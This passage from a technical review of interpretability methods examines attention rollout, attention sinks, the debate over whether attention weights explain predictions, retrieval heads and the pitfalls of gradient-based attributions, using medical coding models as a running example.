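Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in the same paper, tries to trace the weights back to the original words. It averages the heads in each layer and treats the resulting table of weights, A, as the proportions in which positions mix. Because a residual connection also carries each position's own vector forward, rollout gives half the share to the position itself:

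Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

where I is the identity matrix and l numbers the layers. Multiplying the tables gives the share of each input word in each final position:

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Suppose that in the only encoder layer, the full stop gives a weight of 0.8 to "hypertension" and 0.2 to itself, while "hypertension" attends only to itself. With the residual connection, the full stop's vector counts as 40% "hypertension" and 60% full stop. If the final step for I10 then puts 0.9 on the full stop and 0.1 on "hypertension", the word's share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, compared with 0.10 in the plain map.

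In the verb model, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the word replacements from 0.29 to 0.71, only marginally better than the 0.69 for plain first-layer weights. In a larger model trained to recognise the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation with input gradients was just 0.13 with rollout and 0.09 without it. A variant called attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could pass from each word. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, which makes it too slow for hospital notes.

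Rollout tracks only how information mixes across positions. It leaves out the value vectors and the other transformations inside each layer, so the problem with the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 remains. It also weights attention and the residual connection equally by convention, though their actual contributions can differ.

Rollout also does not depend on which output one wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates a token's contribution to the final summary vector regardless of which class has the highest score. A classifier that predicts ten codes from one such vector would have the same rollout map for all ten. The coding models described earlier partly avoid this problem because their last attention step has separate weights for each code.

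In deep models, attention rollout can also produce nearly the same map for every position. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, compared the rows of the rollout table, each of which gives the input shares for one final position. Their coefficient is 1 if two rows have nothing in common and 0 if all rows are identical. It was 0.17 in a model with three layers and 0.0000015 in one with 20, although the models predicted about equally well. The models estimated people's age from blood measurements, and text models may behave differently, but repeatedly multiplying such tables tends to even out the rows.

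In a generative model, the multiplication also favours the start of the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so it keeps whatever share it receives, while later tokens pass some of theirs to earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for it. *AtMan* (2023) proposes a rival method that suppresses attention to parts of the input. It adapted rollout to a generative model and tested both methods on SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts. Rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the new method. *AtMan* was evaluating its own method, but we would expect rollout to do poorly here, given that it was designed for encoder classifiers and has the bias Abnar and Zuidema described.

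### Averaging heads and layers

Which word gets the most weight can depend on how the attention heads are combined into one map. Suppose one of six heads gives "hypertension" a weight of 0.9 and "admitted" 0.1, while the other five give them 0.02 and 0.3. The average is 0.17 for "hypertension" and 0.27 for "admitted". If the map shows the highest weight from any head instead, "hypertension" leads with 0.9 to 0.3. Lopardo and colleagues note that these two methods can give very different explanations. Neither method accounts for how much each head affects the output.

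Even a perfect summary of the attention heads would describe only part of the network. Each layer adds the result of attention to the vector already at that position, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. If the existing vector has length 10 and attention adds one of length 1, most of the sum comes from the existing vector. The feed-forward network can then strengthen or remove what attention added, and the layer's attention weights don't reflect this.

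Medical studies still use such averages. In *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 to sort surgical patients into five classes based on their health before anaesthesia. To see what the model relied on, they averaged the attention weights of all heads in the last layer and listed the 30 phrases that received the most attention from the output token. For one patient in class III, these included "cirrhosis", "diabetes", "nonhealing" and "72-year-old". They write in their discussion that the attention maps "confirm" the model's focus on such terms, "mirroring clinical reasoning".

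The maps cannot support that conclusion. They come from the last layer, where each position can already contain information from all the text before it, and they show neither the value vectors nor whether a position counted for or against the prediction. Clinical highlights were also likely because much of the input was clinical vocabulary. The researchers had removed punctuation and common words such as "the" from the discharge notes, and had turned laboratory values into terms such as "anemia". They did not compare the highlighted phrases with random ones, or delete the highlighted phrases to see whether the prediction changed. Chen and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper, acknowledging that some phrases with high attention were nonspecific or administrative and describing the maps as exploratory. Their model also misclassified every class I patient in the test set, which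 readers could not learn from a list of sensible-looking phrases.

### Attention sinks

In almost every text, some tokens receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. These tokens are called attention sinks, and the first token is often one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token can have the highest weight in 98% of the heads in Llama and similar models. In BERT, the sinks are the special markers at the start and end of a passage, along with full stops in the deeper layers. One rule in the survey counts a token as a sink if it receives more than 1,000 times the average attention, which in a note of 2,000 tokens is more than half of all the attention in a head.

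A common explanation is that softmax forces the weights to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to a head. Only the differences between scores matter, so three tokens each get a weight of one third whether their scores are all −10 or all 10. A head can still add almost nothing to the network if it puts most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. For example, if one token has a score of 10 and the other 1,999 have scores of 0, that token receives 92% of the weight. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT's separator marker fit this explanation.

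The same constraint applies to the final step of a coding model. The weights for I10 add up to 1 even when the note gives no reason to assign the code, so an attention map always highlights some words.

In GPT-2, the attention sink depends on position and hardly at all on the word. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average attention weight of 0.56 across most layers. Erasing the first token's identity left this weight unchanged, but replacing its position signal with the second token's reduced the weight to 0.02. In "The patient was admitted", "The" would therefore receive the most attention, and so would almost any word in its place. Other models have sinks even though they lack one or more of the components that produce GPT-2's, so a remedy for one design may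 not work in another.

A high attention weight on a full stop can thus have two explanations: the full stop may store the diagnosis, as in the later layers of GPT-2, or it may be a sink from which the head takes almost nothing. The length of the value vector helps to distinguish the two, but removing the vector at that position and observing the output is a more direct test.

### When a sink is necessary

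Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that sinks are unavoidable for at least one kind of task, so better training cannot always remove them. In this task, each sequence begins with a start token that has no content, and one later token is marked as a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token, and everywhere else it must output zero.

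The theorem applies to models with a single softmax attention layer. As such a model's largest error approaches zero, its attention weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger. More precisely, for any small ε and δ, there is an error threshold below which all these weights are at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that, at a position where the output must be zero, the model puts noticeable weight on an ordinary token. That token's value vector must then be almost zero, or it would show up in the output. But calculating the average at the trigger requires the same token's content, which a value vector close to zero can't carry. The start token has no content to lose, so it's the only token that can safely receive the weight.

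The theorem applies only when the contents of the ordinary tokens are random draws from a continuous distribution, the start and trigger tokens have fixed marks, and the model consists of attention alone, without residual connections or feed-forward networks. For models with several layers, it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at one position. In Ran-Milo's experiments, which did include residual connections, a model with four layers of four heads developed sinks in some heads but not others. The task is artificial, but it resembles what some heads in real models do, such as one in Gemma that reacts to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

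Sinks form because softmax makes the attention weights add up to a fixed amount. Ran-Milo also proved that attention with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and does not rescale the rest, can solve the same task with no weight on the start token. Penalising sinks while keeping softmax may therefore just move them to another token or layer.

Hiding the attention sink in the finished map doesn't solve the problem either. If a head puts 92% of its weight on the first token because it has nothing to contribute, deleting that token and scaling up the other 8% makes the remaining weights look like an explanation.

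Gated attention instead changes the model by adding a gate, a factor calculated from the input that can shrink a head's output towards zero. The head can then stay inactive without a sink. Su and colleagues list gated attention among the main remedies, and Ran-Milo notes that sinks do not appear in models that use it. The weights in a gated head may be easier to read, but if the head still uses softmax, they add up to 1 even when the gate is closed. A map of such a model that leaves out the gate will highlight words from heads that contributed nothing.

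## Do attention weights explain a prediction? The tests and the dispute

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of the experiments used text classifiers that are older and simpler than today's language models. In these classifiers, a recurrent network, usually a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention step takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. The medical coding models described earlier end in a similar attention step, so the results are relevant to them even though their encoders differ.

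### Comparing the weights with gradients

If attention weights measure how important words are, they should rank the words much as other measures of importance do. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation* by comparing attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. Their tasks ranged from film reviews to question answering, and two used hospital discharge summaries. The model had to decide whether a summary carried the ICD code for diabetes in one of these, and distinguish acute from chronic anaemia in the other.

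They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of words in two rankings. If the rankings order 70% of the pairs the same way and 30% the opposite way, τ is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The table gives the average τ between attention weights and gradients. Where the two classes in a task differed, it gives both values.

| Task | Recurrent encoder | Encoder that keeps words separate |
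|---|---|---|
| Diabetes code | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |

Agreement is much higher when each vector contains information from only one word. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the disagreement arises when the recurrent network mixes information from different words, before the attention step.

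Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the comparison on five hospital tasks. The models predicted readmission within 30 days, death within a year, 25 acute conditions, and complications after hip and knee surgery. The average τ ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 with a recurrent encoder, and from 0.55 to 0.89 with an encoder that kept the words separate.

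A long note contains hundreds of irrelevant words that each method ranks in no meaningful order, which could lower τ even if both methods agree on the important words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that the same noise affects gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet on average their τ with each other was more than 0.2 higher than attention's τ with either of them.

A low τ shows that two rankings differ, but not which one is wrong. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) therefore also measured how well other explanation methods agree with each other. It compared LIME, integrated gradients, the related method DeepLIFT, and two approximations of SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the words.

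In a recurrent classifier, these methods had an average τ of 0.43 with each other and 0.18 with attention, which fits the earlier findings. In DistilBERT, a small transformer, they had an average τ of 0.11 with each other and 0.17 with attention rollout, so they agreed slightly more with attention than with each other. If agreement were the test of a good explanation, at most one of the methods could pass, and we could not tell which one from the correlations.

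Kendall's τ also counts differences that a reader would hardly notice. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) show six maps of a sentence that calls a film "about as interesting as an insurance commercial". The maps highlight roughly the same words, yet their average τ is 0.01. The researchers also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. For instance, if two words contradict each other, it is unclear which matters more.

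They recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention, and that people check whether an explanation matches their intuition for the task. The advice against correlation is sound, but checking an explanation against intuition measures only its plausibility.

### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. Most papers in the dispute are about which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods, such as gradient times input, integrated gradients and the deletion of single words, are designed to answer that question, and unlike attention weights they take the whole computation into account.

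They also reject convenience as a reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one extra pass through the network. If researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients, they could use the gradients instead.

The results from DistilBERT complicate this advice, because a developer who switches to saliency methods has to choose among several that barely agree. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular method and acknowledge that some are unreliable. They show that saliency methods are designed to measure the right quantity, but not that they measure it accurately, and gradients have their own faults. Bastings and Filippova also accept that attention may suit other goals. In one study they cite, highlights from attention trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster.

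Developers can also train a model's attention to look harmless while the model relies on other words, which is a further reason for caution.

### Changing the weights and keeping the prediction

Jain and Wallace also asked whether a different attention map could have produced the same prediction. They changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained model and its word vectors fixed. First they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight and the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of only 0.006.

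Jain and Wallace then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 in the classification tasks. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the film review, the new weights favoured "was" over "waste" and produced the same output of 0.01. A reader of the new map would attribute the verdict to "was". Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so neither map shows why the model reached its verdict.

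In the clinical study, too, Jain and colleagues found that such changes usually had little effect on the predictions. They also tried attention weights based on the sizes of the coefficients in a much simpler model, a logistic regression on word counts, which gives each word the same coefficient regardless of context. The table shows the effect on the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one.

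| Task | Learned weights | Substituted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Readmission | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Acute conditions | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The substituted weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, but most of the losses were small. Jain and colleagues conclude that treating attention weights as explanations of predictions from clinical notes is "unwarranted".

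The diabetes task was an exception. When a summary carried the diabetes code, Jain and Wallace found that shuffling the attention weights changed the output substantially, and that very different weights with the same output were hard to find. They suggest that a few words almost always indicate the code, so the prediction changes sharply if the model no longer attends to them. The same might be true of a code such as I10, whose name often appears in the note.

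### Why the prediction can survive

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why shuffling often has so little effect. The model's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is a weighted average of the scores that each word vector would produce alone, as in the one-layer classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analysed. If those scores are similar, changing the weights barely changes the average. Suppose the vectors at "hypertension", "ACE" and the full stop would give raw scores of 2.2, 2.1 and 2.3. Any set of weights would then give an average between 2.1 and 2.3, and a probability of I10 between 0.89 and 0.91. If the scores were instead 4, 0 and 0, reducing the weight on "hypertension" from 0.67 to 0.09 would lower the probability from 0.94 to 0.59.

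Recurrent classifiers often resemble the first case, because their encoder spreads the evidence over many positions. On news articles, a single word's vector gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89, so it hardly mattered which words received the weight. On the anaemia notes, the average was 0.57. Shuffling the weights accordingly lowered the classifier's F1 by 4 points on news but by 22 points on anaemia. In the diabetes task, every change to the weights reduced F1 to 0. (F1 here refers to the predicted labels, not to highlighted words.)

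These figures limit how far the film review result applies to clinical text. In some clinical models, the weights strongly affect the output, even though the vectors they apply to combine information from several words.

### The reply: one explanation among several

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the conclusion drawn from alternative weights. They first object that "existence does not entail exclusivity". An attention map gives one explanation, and finding another doesn't make it false. If a note mentions hypertension twice and either mention is enough for the model's prediction, a map may reasonably highlight just one.

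This does not fully answer the case of "waste" and "was", since few people would accept "was" as an alternative reason for a bad review. But the vector at "was" may contain information from "waste", so both sets of weights could draw on the same evidence. Either way, the highlighted word alone would mislead a reader.

They also object that researchers can't vary the weights independently of the model that learned them, because the attention component and the output layer trained together and weights set by hand break the link between them. The search also had few constraints. An average film review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to preserve a single number. It did this separately for each review, so it didn't show that one model could produce all these alternative maps.

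As Bastings and Filippova report, Grimsley and colleagues (2020) draw the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. They argue that attention cannot be a causal explanation, because that would require changing the attention weights while everything else stays the same, which is impossible in a neural network. The disagreement is therefore partly about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that if a plausible account is enough, people have to judge the attention maps, which Jain and Wallace did not ask them to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that alternative weights are a real concern if the goal is one faithful account of how the input led to the output.

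### Four tests of attention in a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests to determine when attention is worth interpreting. The simplest trains the model with all attention weights fixed at the same value. If the model performs just as well, the task does not need attention, and attention weights from that task are a poor test of whether attention explains anything. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news tasks from further analysis, so part of the original evidence came from models whose performance barely depended on attention. Bastings and Filippova add that classification may be the wrong kind of task for studying this question, citing work in which equal weights made machine translation much worse.

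Another test trains the same model eight times from different random starting values to measure how much the attention weights vary without an adversarial search. The weights stayed much the same on single sentences from film reviews but varied widely for patients without the diabetes code, which makes the very different weights from the adversarial search less remarkable. This variation is still a concern for users, because two equally accurate coding models could show a coder different highlights for the same note, even if each set of highlights were faithful to its own model.

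Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights contain useful information by giving them to a simpler model that processes each word without access to its neighbours. The table shows this model's F1 score with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
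| Recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it had learned itself. The recurrent model's weights therefore can't be arbitrary, and they tend to favour words that are useful for the task. But a word can help the simple model without having driven the recurrent model's prediction for a given patient, so the result is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem.

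The adversary in the last row comes from their fourth test, which replaces the text-by-text search with a complete model. Training rewards the adversary for matching the original model's predictions and for using different attention weights:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the weights differ. On the diabetes task, one adversary had the same F1 as the original model (0.775), but their weights diverged by 0.41 on average. On full film reviews, another had an F1 of 0.906 and a divergence of 0.41. This confirms the central finding of Jain and Wallace under stricter conditions, although the weights could not move as far as in the original search without degrading the predictions more.

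The adversary's weights were usually poor guides for the simple model, and Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that they are not as good an explanation as the original model's weights. The strongest support comes from the full reviews, where the adversary in the table predicted about as well as the original model, but its weights guided the simple model to an F1 of only 0.700. The diabetes result is less clear because that adversary's own F1 had already fallen to 0.690.

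Tutek and Šnajder are sceptical of the adversary test. An adversary that must copy another model's predictions, including its mistakes, will probably rely on similar patterns in the text, which limits the alternatives it can find. Without expert evidence for each text, a large divergence may mean either a misleading map or a second good explanation.

### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the output layer, and ignored how the encoder had produced those vectors from the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

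Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, which counts in favour of attention, but the effect was often tiny. In one kind of model, the final attention step combines sentences, typically ten or fewer per document. For these models, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of documents across four datasets. Repetition probably explains some of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal its topic.

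They then removed items in order, starting with the highest weight, until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few removals. For comparison, they ranked the items by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. So even at the final step, removing a smaller set of items than the attention ranking required was often enough to change the prediction.

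This gradient ranks the vectors that enter the attention step, so its success doesn't show that a gradient map of the original words would be accurate. The objection that weights shouldn't be separated from the model that learned them also applies here, though setting a few weights to zero is a smaller change than replacing them all.

In models with no encoder, attention did about as well as the gradients or better, and it took far fewer removals to change the prediction. This agrees with the higher correlations in the table above for encoders that keep words separate. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance. They tested only classifiers and warn that whether the decision changes would be too crude a measure for tasks such as translation, where almost any intervention changes some word of the output.

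### Raising attention in generative models

Dangal and Shakya (2026) extended the dispute to generative models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They studied function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation), which may help a model keep track of earlier text. They added a fixed amount δ to the attention score of every function token before the softmax. At the highest setting, δ = 2, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 (16%) in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 (24%) in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

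If attention to function tokens helps the models, increasing it should have improved their use of earlier text. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at long ones, for a net effect near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B did up to 5 percentage points worse. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through the information stored in their vectors, and that average attention describes the computation but does not control it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for long texts, where distant function tokens receive attention but contribute nothing the model uses to answer a question.

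The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The two LLaMA models ran with only two random seeds each, and all the models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although much of the argument depends on distances of 40 to 90. They also applied the same shift to every head in every layer, which could hide opposite effects in different heads. The 16–24% increase is modest because δ = 2 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales it. Even if extra attention to a full stop has no effect, the attention it already receives may matter.

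Dangal and Shakya also hid a fact among three similar ones and tested whether the models could pick it out 80 tokens later. OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. By their figures, attention at 80 tokens had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so the model that kept more of its attention also did better. This seems to conflict with their reading that the result is the opposite of what the decline in attention over distance would predict. However, two models are too few to establish a relationship in either direction.

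### Heads that find the relevant passage

Averages over all heads can conceal a few that do something specific. Wu and colleagues identified "retrieval heads", which copy words from earlier in the text into the answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes their method, in which they hide a passage containing the answer in a long text and track each head's attention while the model writes the answer. A head scores a hit when its largest weight falls on the token in the hidden passage that the model is writing. A head with hits on three of four answer tokens has a retrieval score of 0.75.

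Fewer than 5% of heads behave this way, according to *DySCO* (2026). *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found that disabling these heads made answers about long texts much less accurate, while disabling other heads did not. *HeadMem* (2026) notes that most heads attend to nearby tokens and attention sinks.

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, identified important heads by intervention before looking at their attention. They gave a model a question and a passage with an altered answer, such as one that places Seattle's Space Needle in New York. If the model answered "New York", it must have used the passage. They then ran the model on an unrelated passage and copied individual heads' results from that run into the original run. They counted a head as important if this made the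 model's answer less likely.

Replacing the outputs of about ten heads lowered the answer's average probability to below 0.05. At least one of these heads gave its highest attention weights to the part of the passage that contained the answer. Using the weights of one head, Basu and colleagues traced answers to their source more accurately than strong rival methods did on several question sets. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters in detail, including Llama-3-8B. These results are much better evidence for an attention map than sensible-looking highlights are, because they combine an intervention on the head with a check of where the head attends.

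But the same heads also attended strongly to the answer in the passage when the model was answering from memory. If the passage correctly places the Space Needle in Seattle, a head may attend strongly to "Seattle" even though the model would have given that answer without the passage. The head's attention shows where the answer appears, but only a further intervention can show whether the model used that part of the passage.

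The choice of heads also depends on the definition. A score based on copying misses heads that find a passage by its meaning. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) looked for heads that control how much attention a model gives to relevant text overall. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 5 of the top 20 were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found that heads in four translation models had partly redundant functions, so disabling a single head may understate what it normally contributes.

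These results come mostly from tasks in which the model copies or translates text. A model that assigns the code I10 to a note does not copy it from the note, and may combine the diagnosis with blood pressure readings and drug names. It is not yet known whether a few heads would reveal the evidence for a code in the same way.

### What the tests refute and what they leave standing

The tests show that a prediction may not depend on the words with the largest attention weights, contrary to the usual reading of an attention map. Serrano and Smith removed the items with the largest weights and often saw no change in the prediction. The tests also show that the same prediction can have different attention maps, since both the text-by-text search and the trained adversaries found alternatives.

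The evidence also contradicts the opposite claim, that attention weights are meaningless. Attention weights from a recurrent model helped a simpler model classify texts, and shuffling the weights ruined predictions of the diabetes code. In generative models, disabling a few specific attention heads damages answers that depend on the text. Low correlation between attention weights and gradients supports neither side, at least for transformers, because the alternative methods disagree just as much with each other.

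A particular attention map may therefore still be accurate. This is best supported when the model has mixed little information between words before the attention step, when a few words decide the output, or when an intervention has shown that the attention head affects the output. In a medical coding model, a few words may decide the code for diabetes, while another code depends on findings scattered through the note, so developers would have to test the maps for each code. The tests also provide little evidence about whether highlights help a coder find the right passage quickly, which an unfaithful map could still do.

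## Why gradients can point to the wrong words

A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in a token's embedding, but a coder wants to know whether the word's presence mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gradient predicts the effect of the word's presence only if the model is roughly linear over the whole change from absent to present. Ordinary training does not encourage this linearity, and a user may have no way to check for it.

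### When the evidence appears twice

Suppose a record mentions diabetes twice and the model needs only one mention to assign the code. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when a mention is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the output be

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

With both mentions present, the sum is 2 and the output is at its maximum of 1. If either input drops slightly, bringing the sum to 1.99, the output is still 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. The map leaves both mentions blank, even though removing them both would lower the output from 1 to 0. This effect is called saturation.

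Leave-one-out scores have the same problem here. Removing either mention alone changes nothing, because the other is enough.

Integrated gradients does better. It raises both inputs together from a baseline of zero, so the output is min(1, 2α). Each input's gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each mention gets an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions add up to the full drop of 1, and a coder would probably accept the map.

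But a model that simply adds half a point per mention gets the same map:

| Output | Gradient, each mention | Integrated gradients, each mention | Drop without one mention | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A reader can't tell from an attribution of 0.5 whether the model would still assign the code without one of the mentions. This matters for hospital notes, which often repeat a diagnosis.

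### Choices that change the map

The choice of baseline can change the result completely. If the baseline in the diabetes example already contained one mention, its output would be 1, the same as for the full record. With no difference in output to distribute, integrated gradients would give both mentions 0. For text, researchers have used zeros, mask tokens and, in Neely and colleagues' work, padding tokens as baselines. A token that is identical to the baseline always gets 0, because the formula multiplies its gradient by the difference between the two. If the baseline were made of spaces, the spaces in a note would always get 0, even if the model used the note's layout.

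Madsen and colleagues add that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks are usually unlike anything in the training data, so they raise the same doubt as the edited texts in deletion tests.

The result also depends on the number of points on the path. In the diabetes example, the gradients at five points, α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each mention gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With a single point at α = 1, the method becomes gradient times input and returns 0. Developers can detect this error by comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′), although a correct total doesn't guarantee that each token has the right share.

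A map can explain either the probability of a code or the raw score from which the model calculates it. If p is the probability of a single yes-or-no code, its gradient is the gradient of the raw score multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99, so a confident prediction can have very small gradients. The factor is the same for every token in a plain gradient map, so it doesn't change their ranking. In integrated gradients, the ranking can change because the factor varies along the path.

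In a generative model, a token's probability depends on its own raw score and the scores of competing tokens. Suppose a phrase raises the raw scores for "hypertension" and "hypotension" by 2 each. A map of the raw score for "hypertension" would highlight the phrase, even though the phrase doesn't make that word more likely relative to "hypotension". Raw scores are a common choice for these maps. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) used them for all but one of the methods it compared.

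Researchers must also choose how to turn the numbers for one embedding into a token score. Suppose gradient times input gives 3 and −3 for the two entries of "ACE", and 1 and 1 for those of "hypertension". Summing them gives 0 and 2, so "hypertension" ranks first. Taking the length of each vector, as Edin and colleagues did in their coding study, gives 4.2 and 1.4, so "ACE" ranks first. The sum is closer to what a coder wants to know because it estimates the effect of shrinking the whole embedding to zero, whereas the length also counts contributions that cancel out.

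When a model splits a word into several tokens, the word's score depends on whether the token scores are added or averaged. Suppose each of the nine pieces of "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" scores 0.1 and "jaundice", a single token, scores 0.3. Adding the pieces gives the long word 0.9, which ranks it above "jaundice", but averaging them gives it 0.1, which ranks it below. Adding preserves the total, but it can favour a word just because it has many pieces.

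### Inputs that correspond to no text

The vector halfway between the embeddings of a padding token and "diabetes" does not correspond to any word. Ordinary training shows a model only the finite set of embeddings in its vocabulary, but integrated gradients gives the gradient at each blend along the path as much weight as the gradient at the real note. In the diabetes example, the entire attribution comes from the first half of the path, where each mention's embedding is still closer to padding than to "diabetes". No doctor could write such a record in actual words, and training does not determine how a real model should respond to it.

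*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared integrated gradients with leave-one-out scores in BERT. The average correlation was −0.05 on short texts from film reviews and 0.00 on full reviews. Saturation could explain part of this, since leave-one-out scores miss repeated evidence. But integrated gradients also did badly when the researchers removed many words in the order the method ranked them. On the full reviews, removing the lowest-ranked words did more damage than removing the highest-ranked ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the blended inputs, the baseline or something else was responsible.

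### Noise, softmax and normalisation

Gradients can also become noisy as networks get deeper, because they may change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. Achtibat and colleagues saw this noise clearly in image transformers but found no visible noise in large language models. If random noise were the main problem, SmoothGrad should help, because it averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input. But in Llama 2, it scored worse than random highlights at explaining the next word in Wikipedia articles.

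Depth alone is therefore unlikely to explain why gradient maps of language models are poor. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) names attention heads and layer normalisation as the main causes. This fits the comparison by Neely and colleagues, in which integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a rank correlation of 0.87 in a recurrent network but 0.05 in DistilBERT on short film-review texts.

In attention, gradients can point to the wrong words when several tokens carry the same evidence. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If one of the first two tokens loses its attention score, softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The output falls only if both lose their scores. Edin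 and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

The gradient disappears for the same reason. Let aⱼ be the score of token j before the softmax, sⱼ its weight afterwards, and gⱼ the effect of that weight on the output. Then

∂f/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

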